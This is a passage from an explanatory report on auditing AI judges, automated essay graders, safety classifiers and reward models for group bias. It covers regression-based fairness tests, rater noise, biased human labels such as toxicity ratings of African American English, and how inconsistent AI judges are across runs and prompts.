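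The comparison in the last row gives the right result for both graders, because random errors that average zero don't shift an average. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares AI judges with workers' ratings on a nine-point scale, relies on this when it reports that most judges score lower than the workers do. But the comparison requires the grader and the raters to use the scale in the same way. If a grader pulls every score towards the middle, giving 0.8 points for each point of quality, the focal group in the example averages −0.8 instead of −1. The grader seems generous to that group, although it scores equally good texts alike. Averages can also hide errors at a cutoff. One judge in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, but its scores bunched near the acceptance threshold of 7, and it accepted 78.4% of cases, compared with the workers'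 61.1%.

For safety classifiers, comparing error rates and comparing what a score means give different answers whenever one group sends a larger share of harmful messages than the other. Suppose half of the reference group's messages are harmful but only a fifth of the focal group's are. Suppose also that scores for harmful messages have the same distribution in both groups, as do scores for harmless ones. At any threshold, the classifier then catches the same share of harmful messages and blocks the same share of harmless ones in each group. In the logistic regression, however, the focal group's intercept is lower by 1.39. At the score where half of the reference group's messages are harmful, only 20% of the focal group's are. It is therefore correct to call the classifier fair based on its error rates, and also correct to say that its scores overstate the focal group's harm.

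### When random error changes a slope

Random error flattens both groups' lines equally if reliability is the same in both groups, but the slopes differ if reliability differs. Zhu's simulations with an AI judge showed that this difference can arise even when the grader makes errors of the same size for everyone, because reliability also depends on how much the texts vary in quality.

In the example, the true scores have a variance of 1 if the errors have a variance of 0.43. If the focal group's texts are more alike, with a true variance of only 0.25, their reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.43), or about 0.37, and the observed slopes are 0.7 and 0.37. A class of beginners who all write at about the same level could produce such a result. The grader distinguishes between that group's texts less reliably, but only because their true scores differ less. Aguinis and Culpepper note that Dahlke and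 Sackett also found unequal reliability in admissions tests, with lower reliability for Black students than for white students.

Noise in the criterion scatters points around a straight regression line but doesn't tilt the line. Reward-model audits use choices instead of ratings, so noise does change the slope. Suppose a reward margin of 2 should lead people to choose the better answer 88% of the time, but a fifth of one group's choices are random clicks. That group will choose the better answer only 80% of the time, and the slope at that margin will fall from 1 to about 0.7. A group of careless raters can therefore look like a group whose preferences the reward model fails to predict.

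### Omitted variables

The term v is not zero if something else affects the ratings and is related to the true score. Suppose teachers reward originality, which an essay grader doesn't measure. If original essays tend to be better in other respects in the reference group (a covariance of 0.3) but not in the focal group (a covariance of zero), the slopes in the example become 0.91 and 0.70. If the focal group's essays are more original on average, its intercept rises instead.

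For college grades, one such variable is the difficulty of the courses that students choose. Aguinis and Culpepper cite average grades of 3.36 in education and 2.78 in chemistry, so a group that favours education courses will get better grades than its test scores predict, through no fault of the test. Whether a grader is at fault for missing originality depends on what its score is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure essay quality, and originality is part of quality, the grader is less valid for a group whose strength is originality. If the gap arose because teachers rewarded neat handwriting, it would not be the grader's fault.

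In audits of AI judges, the omitted variable is often the quality of the material being judged. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five language models to assess applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care, and varied only the applicants' names. When they reworded the instructions on a subset of the hiring applications, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. But the Black names in that subset were on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 at baseline, compared with 3.39 for the others. When they compared the names on the same applications, the gap was 0.01.

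Claims that AI judges favour their own writing have a similar weakness. A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a better one may be biased, or it may find the question too hard to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) controls for quality by matching the texts, and finds that the bias in its experiment came from labels saying who had written them. With two judges excluded because they barely distinguished between texts, the label had a significant effect on the average score (0.47), but the actual source did not (0.08).

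The scoring instructions can also be an omitted variable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied halo, the tendency to let a general impression of an essay affect the marks for separate qualities such as grammar and structure. AI judges showed at least as much halo as trained humans when the two groups had used different scoring schemes, but when both had used the same scheme, no judge credibly showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the human raters.

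Adding every available variable to the regression can hide the grader's bias. Suppose an auditor controls for the number of grammatical errors, using software that counts features of a dialect as errors. If the grader penalises the same features, the error count will absorb the penalty and the group difference will vanish from the results. A control variable should legitimately affect the rating and be measured in a way that doesn't depend on the group.

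### When people rate only some of the texts

Colleges can't observe the grades that rejected applicants would have earned there. Testing specialists call the resulting loss of variation "range restriction." It also affects graders if people check only texts that score above a cutoff or only messages that a filter has flagged.

Suppose scores and ratings correlate at 0.6 in both groups and have a standard deviation of 1, but the focal group's average score is 1 point lower. A company has people rate only the texts that score above the reference group's average, which are half of the reference group's texts and 16% of the focal group's. Among the rated texts, the correlation falls to about 0.41 in the reference group and 0.32 in the focal group, so the data show differential validity that doesn't exist across all the texts.

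Selecting texts by a score cutoff alone doesn't distort the regression lines, because people still rate a representative sample of the texts at each score that passes. Selection that also uses other information does distort them. If a moderator can approve low-scoring texts that seem good, the low-scoring texts that people rate will be unusually good, and the line will be too flat. If moderators do this more for one group than for the other, the groups' lines will differ. The simplest protection is to have people rate a random sample of all texts, including those the system would discard.

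Selection can also mislead because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose an auditor sorts essays by a human rating with a reliability of 0.7. Essays rated 2 points above their group's mean deserve, on average, to be only 1.4 points above it, because luck helped raise their ratings. A fair grader scores them 1.4 points above the mean, so it appears to mark them 0.6 points too low. It also appears to mark essays rated 2 points below the mean 0.6 points too high. The grader therefore seems harsh on good writers and soft on weak ones, but if the auditor sorted the essays by the grader's scores instead, the human raters would seem to have the same fault.

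An auditor who checks a grader in thirty languages and then investigates the one with the largest gap may be investigating sampling noise. If the grader has no bias in any language and each measured gap has a standard error of 0.1, the largest of the thirty gaps will be about 0.2 on average. That gap will probably shrink on new data, and a developer who adjusted the grader in the meantime might wrongly conclude that the adjustment reduced it.

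### Scales with a floor and a ceiling

Many audits use a difference-in-differences design, which compares a change in one group with the change in another. For example, an auditor might test whether an AI judge is more lenient than human raters towards one group than towards another. This comparison can be misleading when scores are capped at 10. Suppose human raters correctly give reference-group essays 9.5 and focal-group essays 6, and the judge adds 1 point to every essay, up to the cap. The focal group's scores rise by 1 point to 7, but the reference group's rise by only half a point to 10. The judge therefore appears to favour the focal group by half a point, even though it is equally lenient to both groups.

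*Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* (2024) describes the same problem in studies of unemployment. If the shares of two groups that have found work differ by 20 percentage points, that gap can last only if no more than 80% of the slower group ever finds a job, since no share can exceed 100%. Gaps between the groups therefore tend to narrow over time even if a job programme has no effect, and a researcher who compares the groups' changes would mistake the narrowing for an effect of the programme.

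A floor on scores can distort differences between conditions just as much. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment in their users, had two AI judges score the same conversations. Its pre-registered tests, which the researchers fixed before seeing the results, all subtracted the control score from the treatment score. One judge rarely gave a 0, so it scored as neutral many answers that the other judge scored as good at keeping a distance. Its average control score was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the other judge. This left less room for the treatment to raise scores, and 8 of the 24 effects were negative under this judge, compared with 1 under the other. Both of the Claude models tested had negative effects on all three dimensions under this judge. Yet the two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A judge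 can evidently rank chatbots reliably and still give misleading differences between conditions. The floor here came from how one judge used the scale, so checking the scale's printed range would not have revealed it.

Rounding alone can create an apparent group difference. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, studied whether language models treat combinations of identities differently from what each identity would predict separately. They built 150 datasets with no such interaction. (A slope difference is also an interaction, between the group and the score.) Their method should have raised a false alarm in at most 5% of the datasets. When they rounded the answers to whole points on a rating scale, their method raised false alarms in 20%, and each of the other published methods they tried did so in at least 73%.

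The ceiling might matter in real peer review data. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same papers. The AI-assisted reviews rated papers written with AI help 0.340 points higher than the human reviews did, and other papers 0.244 points higher. Because both kinds of review covered the same papers, these gaps can't be due to one group of reviewers having better papers. But the difference of 0.096 between the two gaps is weak evidence of favouritism (p = 0.058), and it could also arise if the papers written with AI help had lower human ratings and so had more room to rise.

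One way to check for a ceiling effect is to look at scores that did not start near the maximum. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined whether AI judges change their scores when they can see an earlier one. Scores fell, and they fell further when they had started close to the maximum of 5, as expected from a ceiling effect. However, scores that started away from the ceiling still fell by an average of 0.227 points, so the ceiling could not be the whole explanation.

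Another option is a Tobit model, a regression that treats a score at the limit as "at least this high" or "at most this low". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalised AI-written scenarios affect people's attitudes to policy risks, used one to check its ordinary regression. In one of its two experiments, the scenarios increased the share of people who gave the highest answer by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the question, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. In the other, nearly the same share of people gave the highest answer to the question most prone to a ceiling with and without the scenarios, and both methods gave the same estimate. A Tobit model must assume how scores would be distributed beyond the limit, so where possible it is better to use texts that are neither nearly perfect nor hopeless.

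### How many texts an audit needs

A finding of no difference is informative only if the audit could have detected one. Suppose scores and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at about 0.5, and the groups' slopes differ by 0.2. With 400 texts, of which 40 come from the focal group, a conventional significance test detects the difference about 28% of the time. With 200 texts from each group, it detects the difference about 64% of the time. To reach 80%, an auditor would need roughly 1,640 texts if 10% came from the focal group, but only 590 if half did. Unreliable scores make the difference harder to detect. With a reliability of 0.7, a true slope difference of 0.2 shows up as 0.14, which roughly doubles the number of texts required.

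Audits of AI judges are often smaller than this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 responses per condition in its main audit and describes the result as a worked example rather than a powered test. If a judge wrongly flags 20% of 48 responses, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked more carefully what their audit could miss. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. To check whether they would have detected a bias, they planted artificial disparities in the data. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller one included zero. They also ran an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a stated size. In hiring, they could rule out a penalty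 of more than 0.052 rank positions, which is smaller than the 0.067 reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. In lending and medical triage, the smallest penalties they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 may exist there.

### The dispute over admissions and job tests

Like Cleary's study, most early studies of admissions tests found small intercept differences and no slope differences, and the tests tended to overpredict Black students' grades. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010) argued that the method produced this pattern. They simulated almost 16 billion samples and concluded that Cleary's procedure tends to miss slope differences and to find intercept differences in favour of minority groups where none exist. The false gap of 0.3 in the example with a reliability of 0.7 is one such intercept difference.

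Mattern and Patterson (2013), who worked for the College Board, the owner of the SAT, responded with data on more than 475,000 students and again found that the test consistently overpredicted Black students' grades. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016) reanalysed these data and found that the bias varied between colleges. Dahlke and Sackett's later dMod analysis found mostly small overprediction, while Aguinis and Culpepper's AIC comparison favoured separate regression lines in every cohort.

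Research on job tests has reached a similar impasse over range restriction. Berry and colleagues (2020) combined 305 samples and concluded that tests of cognitive ability often underpredict the performance of Hispanic applicants. Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2023) used 119 studies of one test battery and found overprediction. They disagreed partly over whether to correct the gap in test scores for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues didn't, because most of their studies had tested people who already had the job and the data showed little sign of restriction. Oh and colleagues (2023) objected that employers rarely hire at random, so some restriction is almost certain. Sackett and colleagues replied that a correction requires information about the original applicants, which researchers usually lack. The estimated direction of the bias therefore depends partly on this missing information.

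The dMod and AIC results on college admissions can both be right, but neither shows that the test causes the differences. If the grader in the example is fair, the human ratings are as noisy as its scores, and the two groups are equally large, two lines fitted to about 300 texts will usually have a better AIC than one line, and dMod will be about 0.25 in the direction of overprediction. Overprediction is therefore poor evidence that a test favours a group. This doesn't refute Aguinis and Culpepper, who count any difference between the lines as predictive bias and whose formulas show how unreliability and omitted variables produce such differences.

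Culpepper and colleagues' study suggests that overprediction may even conceal a bias against the group. They found that the SAT mathematics test violated measurement invariance in 74.5% of the Black–white cohorts and 29.9% of the Hispanic–white cohorts. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than white students with the same estimated ability. If that estimate is right, the test understated Black students' ability while, by most accounts, overpredicting their grades. The grader that deducts 0.43 points and passes Cleary's test shows how a penalty and random error can offset each other.

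An auditor of a grader can settle questions that admissions researchers have to argue about. Colleges can't admit applicants at random to see how they would do, but an auditor can have people rate a random sample of texts, with equal numbers from the focal and reference groups. The auditor can also have two people rate each text independently, which gives the reliability of the ratings in each group, and can calculate the regression in both directions. Where a name or label identifies the group, the auditor can submit the same text with each group's name or label, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. This isolates the effect of the name or label, but it can't reveal a penalty for the way members of the group write.

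## What if the human ratings used as the standard are wrong or differ between groups?

The tests described so far use human ratings as the standard. Auditors can estimate and correct for random errors in those ratings, but a bias that the raters share is harder to deal with, because a grader trained on their ratings learns it too. Testing specialists call it criterion bias when the outcome used to check a score is itself unfair to a group.

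Take teachers who deduct δ points (the Greek letter delta) from every essay in a dialect, and a grader that deducts d points. If T is the true quality of a dialect essay, then, leaving out random error, its human rating Y and its score X are

Y = T − δ

X = T − d

which gives Y = X + (d − δ). For essays in the standard language, Y = X. The gap between the two regression lines is therefore d − δ, so Cleary's test measures the grader's bias minus the teachers' bias.

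| | Fair teachers | Teachers deduct 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair grader** | Gap of 0: looks fair | Gap of −1: looks too generous to the dialect |
| **Grader deducts 1 point** | Gap of +1: looks too harsh on the dialect | Gap of 0: looks fair |

A grader trained on biased marks tends to learn the teachers' bias, so that both deduct a point and the lines coincide. If a developer then removed the grader's penalty, the grader would become fair but start to fail the test. Collecting more marks from the same teachers wouldn't help.

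### Toxicity labels for African American English

The best-known example concerns African American English, a dialect common among African Americans. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that paid workers had labelled for toxicity. They estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in the dialect. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on the first collection and ran it on other tweets. It gave dialect tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in English typical of white users.

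On held-out tweets, the first classifier agreed with the workers' labels on 94.3% of dialect tweets and 87.5% of the others, so accuracy would have misleadingly suggested that it worked better for the dialect. Among tweets that workers had not considered offensive, however, it flagged 46.3% of those in the dialect and 9.0% of the others. Such a gap in false-positive rates can also arise when the labels are right, if one group has more offensive tweets in the collection. The correlations have the same weakness. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

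Their experiment is better evidence about the labels. They had separate groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, and told some groups which dialect each tweet was probably in. Workers who weren't told said that a dialect tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings, compared with 33.1% for workers who were told. The tweets were the same, so the labels depended partly on what the workers assumed about the author. But this doesn't settle which labels were right. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have rated more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

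Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in 2019, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English. The review also describes *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers as the 2019 study, which found that raters with more racist beliefs rated the dialect as more toxic and anti-Black posts as less toxic. But choosing raters with the opposite views may not remove the bias. White raters and liberal raters considered dialect tweets slightly more racist than merely vulgar ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while Black raters and conservative raters did not.

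Using language models as raters doesn't remove the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested rated texts in the dialect as less professional in tone, and 18 rated them as more toxic. The gap was much smaller for toxicity (0.091) than for tone (0.774). The paper attributes the gap in tone to prejudice, since the dialect has its own consistent rules. But the same ratings might be accurate if the task were to predict how most employers would react to the text.

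### Wrong answers, noise and real disagreement

Human ratings can fail as a standard in three ways, and "equally valid" means something different in each case.

| What is wrong with the ratings | Example | What "equally valid" means |
|---|---|---|
| There is one correct answer, and raters get it wrong. | Raters prefer a fluent proof that contains an error. | The score is related to correctness in the same way in every group. |
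| Raters share a standard but apply it inconsistently. | Two trained teachers give the same essay a 3 and a 4. | The score is related in the same way to the mark that raters would give on average. |
| Groups want different things. | One group likes blunt advice and another finds it rude. | The score predicts each group's own judgement equally well. |

If groups want different things, a single score may be unable to serve them all. Imagine that most people in one group and most people in another choose different answers on 20% of the pairs they compare. On each of those pairs, the score has to go against one of the groups. It can match each group's majority on at most 90% of all pairs if it treats them equally, or match one group on 100% and the other on 80%. No improvement in the grader changes this limit, so someone has to decide how much weight each group gets, or give the groups separate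 scores. (Studies that compare reward models with opinion surveys run into this problem.)

Toxicity can fit more than one row because whether a post threatens someone is close to a factual question, but whether a joke is offensive may have a different answer for the people it is about. Sap and colleagues asked workers both whether a tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. In the group told nothing about the tweets' dialect, 26.9% of ratings were yes for the first question and 42.5% for the second, so the wording of the question also changes the standard.

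### Predicting the true score instead of one rater's mark

Educational testing has a good method for inconsistent raters. Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey describe it in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023). They treat a human mark H as

H = T + ε

where T is now the average mark that all potential raters would give the answer, and ε is the error of the rater who happened to mark it.

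Nobody observes T, but it is enough to have two people mark some of the answers. Subtracting one mark from the other cancels T, so the variance of the difference is twice the error variance, σ²(ε). The auditor then wants to fit

M = β0 + β1T + β2G + error

where M is the grader's score, G marks the focal group, and β2 is the grader's bias at equal true scores. Rater error would flatten the slope if H stood in for T, so errors-in-variables regression subtracts the error variance:

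β1 = Cov(M, H) / (Var(H) − σ²(ε))

The covariance and variance here are those within groups.

In the previous section's example, noise in the human ratings made a fair grader look 0.3 points too harsh on the focal group, whose true scores were 1 point lower on average. The ratings have a variance of 1.43, of which 0.43 is error, and their covariance with the fair grader's scores is 1. Subtracting the error variance gives a corrected slope of 1 / (1.43 − 0.43) = 1 and an estimated bias of −1 − 1 × (−1) = 0. For the grader that deducts 0.43 points from the focal group, the correction changes the estimate from −0.73 to −0.43, which is the actual penalty. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) uses a related method that replaces the true score with a combination of the human mark and the grader's score.

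The chapter tests a simple grader, which scores answers by the pairs of letters in them, on three reading questions. On two questions, the differences between ethnic groups were small. On the third, which had a four-point scale, the grader favoured Asian students by 0.22 points over American Indian and Alaska Native students with the same true score. Asian students had more often repeated words from the question, and the grader gave higher scores for the letter pairs in those words.

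This method corrects for noise but not for criterion bias. If all potential raters would deduct 0.43 points from a dialect essay, the deduction is part of T, and a grader that makes the same deduction gets an estimated bias of zero. The chapter assumes that the human marks are fair and says that test makers must check this first. One way to check is to have people rate a dialect version and a standard-language version of the same text, although someone still has to judge that the versions are equally good.

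### Does the choice of raters change the verdict?

When some raters may be biased against a group, one alternative is to use ratings from its members. Dorn, Chance and colleagues did this in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), which tested classifiers that detect emotions. For tweets with many features of African American English, they used only labels from African Americans who speak it. Among tweets not labeled as angry, the popular classifier SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 60% of those with many dialect features and 25% of the others. Profanity influenced both the classifiers and the raters from outside the group more than it influenced the dialect speakers. The dialect speakers generally reported more emotion than the outsiders did, so the gap probably isn't because they were reluctant to see anger. But only three dialect speakers provided labels, which Dorn and colleagues call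 "silver" because so few people can't represent a whole community.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two panels disagreed about whether it was toxic for 27.5% of posts. Disagreement between individual raters could explain a rate this high, even without a difference between groups. The raters' average agreement coefficient was about 0.36. At that level of agreement, two panels of three people from the same population would disagree on about 27% of posts, if ratings are roughly normally distributed.

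The direction of the differences is more informative, because chance wouldn't favour one direction. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but they rated posts about Asians as less toxic. Existing toxicity detectors agreed with group members' labels on 63.6% of posts on average, hardly better than the figure of about 60% for calling every post harmless. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) also found that people were slightly more sensitive to hate against their own group, but not always. An auditor therefore can't assume that group members will always be the stricter raters.

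Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, made a broader comparison with the DIVE dataset. They recruited 637 people from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and had them rate the harm in 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. People from 20 to 30 of the groups rated each image. Rastogi and colleagues compared these ratings with the majority vote of raters trained in safety policy and with two safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlavaGuard. The policy raters classified 24% of the images as unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and LlavaGuard 34%.

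All three passed 307 of the 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotyping. Measured against the most common rating among the diverse raters, all three had high false-negative rates on these images, passing many that the diverse raters considered harmful. The policy raters and LlavaGuard missed fewer sexual and violent images. A classifier could therefore look good on bias and stereotyping when compared with policy raters but poor when compared with a wider public.

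These false-negative rates probably overstate how often the classifiers fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. The two groups of raters also used different standards. The policy raters applied written guidelines, while the diverse raters said how harmful they found an image and how harmful others might find it, and the researchers used the higher of the two answers. Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, so the researchers can't separate the effect of policy training from that of background.

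A simulation within the diverse pool avoids this problem, since everyone answered the same questions. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group would usually flag and the others would usually pass. Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each had 24 to 28 such images out of the 450 on bias, or about 6%. So the choice of raters can reverse the verdict, but only on a small share of images.

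Raters within the same demographic group also often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.24 among all raters, 0.26 among Black raters, and 0.23 between Black raters and other raters. A single Black rater is therefore a poor guide to the group's average opinion, so an audit needs many ratings from each group.

### Can an AI model estimate a group's views?

Because those ratings are expensive, researchers have tried asking language models what a group would think. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with those of human annotators. They used 120 online comments that about 55 women and 54 men each had already rated as toxic or not, and added ratings from about 15 non-binary people per comment. Other people and several language models then estimated what percentage of each group would call each comment toxic.

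For the average of k estimates, the expected squared error is

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the estimators' shared bias, V is the variance of their individual errors, and γ is the correlation between those errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. This explains how a model can do better than a single member of the group. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 as an estimate of that share. A model that always estimates 50% is off by 20 percentage points, so its squared error is 0.04, about the same as that of an average of five women's answers. Averaging 50 women's answers reduces the error to about 0.004, while the model's error stays at 0.04 even if it is asked 50 times.

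Similarly, a single estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers. It was also more accurate than one person's estimate of the group's views, even when that person belonged to the group. People usually did even worse when estimating another group's views, especially women estimating men's views.

For an audit of bias, however, the difference between groups matters more than either group's average. A model that gives the same answer for everyone could still estimate both averages fairly well. Amin and colleagues therefore correlated the estimated differences between groups with the actual ones. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people. For men and non-binary people, people judging their own group reached a correlation of 0.31, significantly better than several of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1 32B at 0.05. Models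 also tended to make larger errors for less common groups, and often for narrower ones, and human ratings are hardest to collect for these groups.

Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its estimates worse. For example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that a comment that included "MEN ARE TRASH" didn't target non-binary people and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. The model had applied its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions. If an auditor used such estimates to check an AI judge that made the same mistake, the estimates and the judge would agree and the audit would miss the error, as it does when a grader copies biased raters.

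### Alternatives to human ratings

Checkable answers are the best standard where they exist. A computer can check a proof or run a program, and an auditor can plant errors in a text, as Zhu did with science answers. These checks avoid the raters' prejudices, but they cover only part of what most graders measure. For example, a program may pass every test but come with an explanation that beginners can't follow. The auditor also has to make sure the checkable tasks suit each group equally well.

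Later outcomes, such as a student's grades or whether a customer had to ask for help again, show whether a score predicts something useful. But they take time to collect, and other factors affect them, as course difficulty affects college grades in admissions research. They can also carry the original bias. If the teachers who penalise a dialect in essays also give the final grades, those grades will seem to confirm the automated grader's penalty. For a safety filter, the outcome may never occur, because a blocked message has no readers to complain about it.

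Ratings by group members are the most direct evidence of what the group wants. They are weaker evidence about facts, since belonging to a group doesn't make someone better at checking a proof. They are also expensive. DIVE paid each rater $22.50, or about $14,000 for 1,000 images. Recruitment can also be difficult. Amin and colleagues had far fewer ratings from non-binary people than from women or men because they couldn't find enough participants.

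An auditor with a limited budget could check the factual part of a score against known answers and collect human ratings only for a random sample of the rest, with enough raters from each group to estimate that group's average view. If the verdict on the grader depends on which group's ratings are the standard, the auditor should report each result separately. Averaging them would hide the disagreement and give the largest group the most weight.

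## How inconsistent are automated graders?

The same text can get different scores when someone reruns an automated grader, rewords its instructions, switches to another grader or updates to a newer version. These changes have different effects on a comparison of groups.

| What changes | Usual effect on scores | Effect on the groups' regression lines |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Random error | Flattens the slopes, more so for a group whose scores are noisier |
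| The wording or order of the prompt | A shift that most texts share, plus errors on individual texts | Shifts an intercept if the groups get different prompts; flattens the slopes if prompts vary at random |
| The grader | A difference in severity, sometimes a narrower spread of scores, and disagreement about individual texts | Shifts an intercept if different graders mark different groups; a narrower spread makes the slopes steeper |
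| The version | The same as a change of grader | Shifts an intercept if the new version marks more of one group's texts |

A shift that applies to every essay, such as a judge taking off 100 points, doesn't change the gap between the two groups. Problems start when one dataset combines scores from different prompts, graders or versions.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Testing specialists separate these effects with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989. In this model, a rating depends on the quality of the work, the difficulty of the item (a question or a line in a marking scheme) and the severity of the rater:

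log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a rating of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the rating just below it.
- θ (theta) is the quality of the work.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the item. High marks may be harder to get for originality than for spelling.
- α (alpha) is the severity of the rater.
- τₖ (tau) is the extra difficulty of getting from k − 1 to k.

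Suppose a text's θ is 1 and the other terms for the step from 3 to 4 are zero. Then 73% of its ratings of 3 or 4 will be 4s. If the rater's severity is 1 instead of zero, half will be 4s.

Severity lowers the log-odds equally for every text, so this version of the model can't represent a rater who is harsh only toward one group. To test for that, researchers add a term for each combination of rater and group, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for hate speech in *Rating the Raters* (2026). The model also assumes that every rater's scores respond equally strongly to quality, which isn't always true of AI judges.

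### Repeated runs

The most detailed evidence on essays comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, which fixed its hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve AI judges from four providers marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English school essays from the public ASAP dataset. Each judge marked every essay at least three times.

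Run-to-run variation made up only 7.8% of the variance in the ENEM marks. Depending on the judge, between 38% and 100% of that variation came from the audit's temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Temperature hardly affected severity, as no judge's average mark changed by more than 9 points when the temperature was zero.

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found similar stability when it ran an AI grader four times on 435 exam papers marked out of 40. The average mark changed by less than 0.1 points, and the marks for 87.1% of papers stayed within a 2-point range, but 23 candidates passed in some runs and failed in others. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found much less stability in a GPT model, whose repeated marks for software-engineering coursework agreed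 poorly with one another.

### Changes of wording or order

An AI judge can give the same verdict almost every time it sees the same input and still be influenced by something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges in March and April 2026, and measured how often their verdicts on pairs of answers changed when the two answers swapped places. The table shows six of the judges. MT-Bench tests whether judges match people's preferences, and JudgeBench tests whether they can find the objectively correct answer.

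| Judge | Agreement with itself across runs (MT-Bench) | Verdicts changed by swapping (MT-Bench) | Verdicts changed by swapping (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |

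Of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself most and also had the strongest preference for one position. If an audit always showed it the dialect answer second, this preference would look like a bias for or against the dialect. Random ordering prevents that, but the position preference then adds noise and flattens the slope. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) isolates position preference by giving a judge two identical answers, so that any steady preference must be for a position.

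Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) padded answers with a fixed, harmless string and measured a length bias of roughly 0.13 in MiniMax's judges. One of these judges, MiniMax M2.7, had a correlation of 0.0004 in Norman and colleagues' larger audit. A near-zero correlation across ordinary answers evidently doesn't rule out an effect of padding.

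Rewording the marking instructions can also change which judges are harsh. When the essay audit paraphrased its Portuguese instructions, the judges' order from lenient to harsh stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.89), but the correlation was only 0.56 for the English instructions. Asking for one overall mark for an ENEM essay, instead of five separate marks, shifted severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks, depending on the judge.

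Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, ranging from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Reversing the order of the questions significantly reduced four models' odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, by between 24% and 46%. These four models scored lowest on a general index of ability.

Small edits may change a judge's slope as well as its intercept. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses a model that allows for both:

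P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

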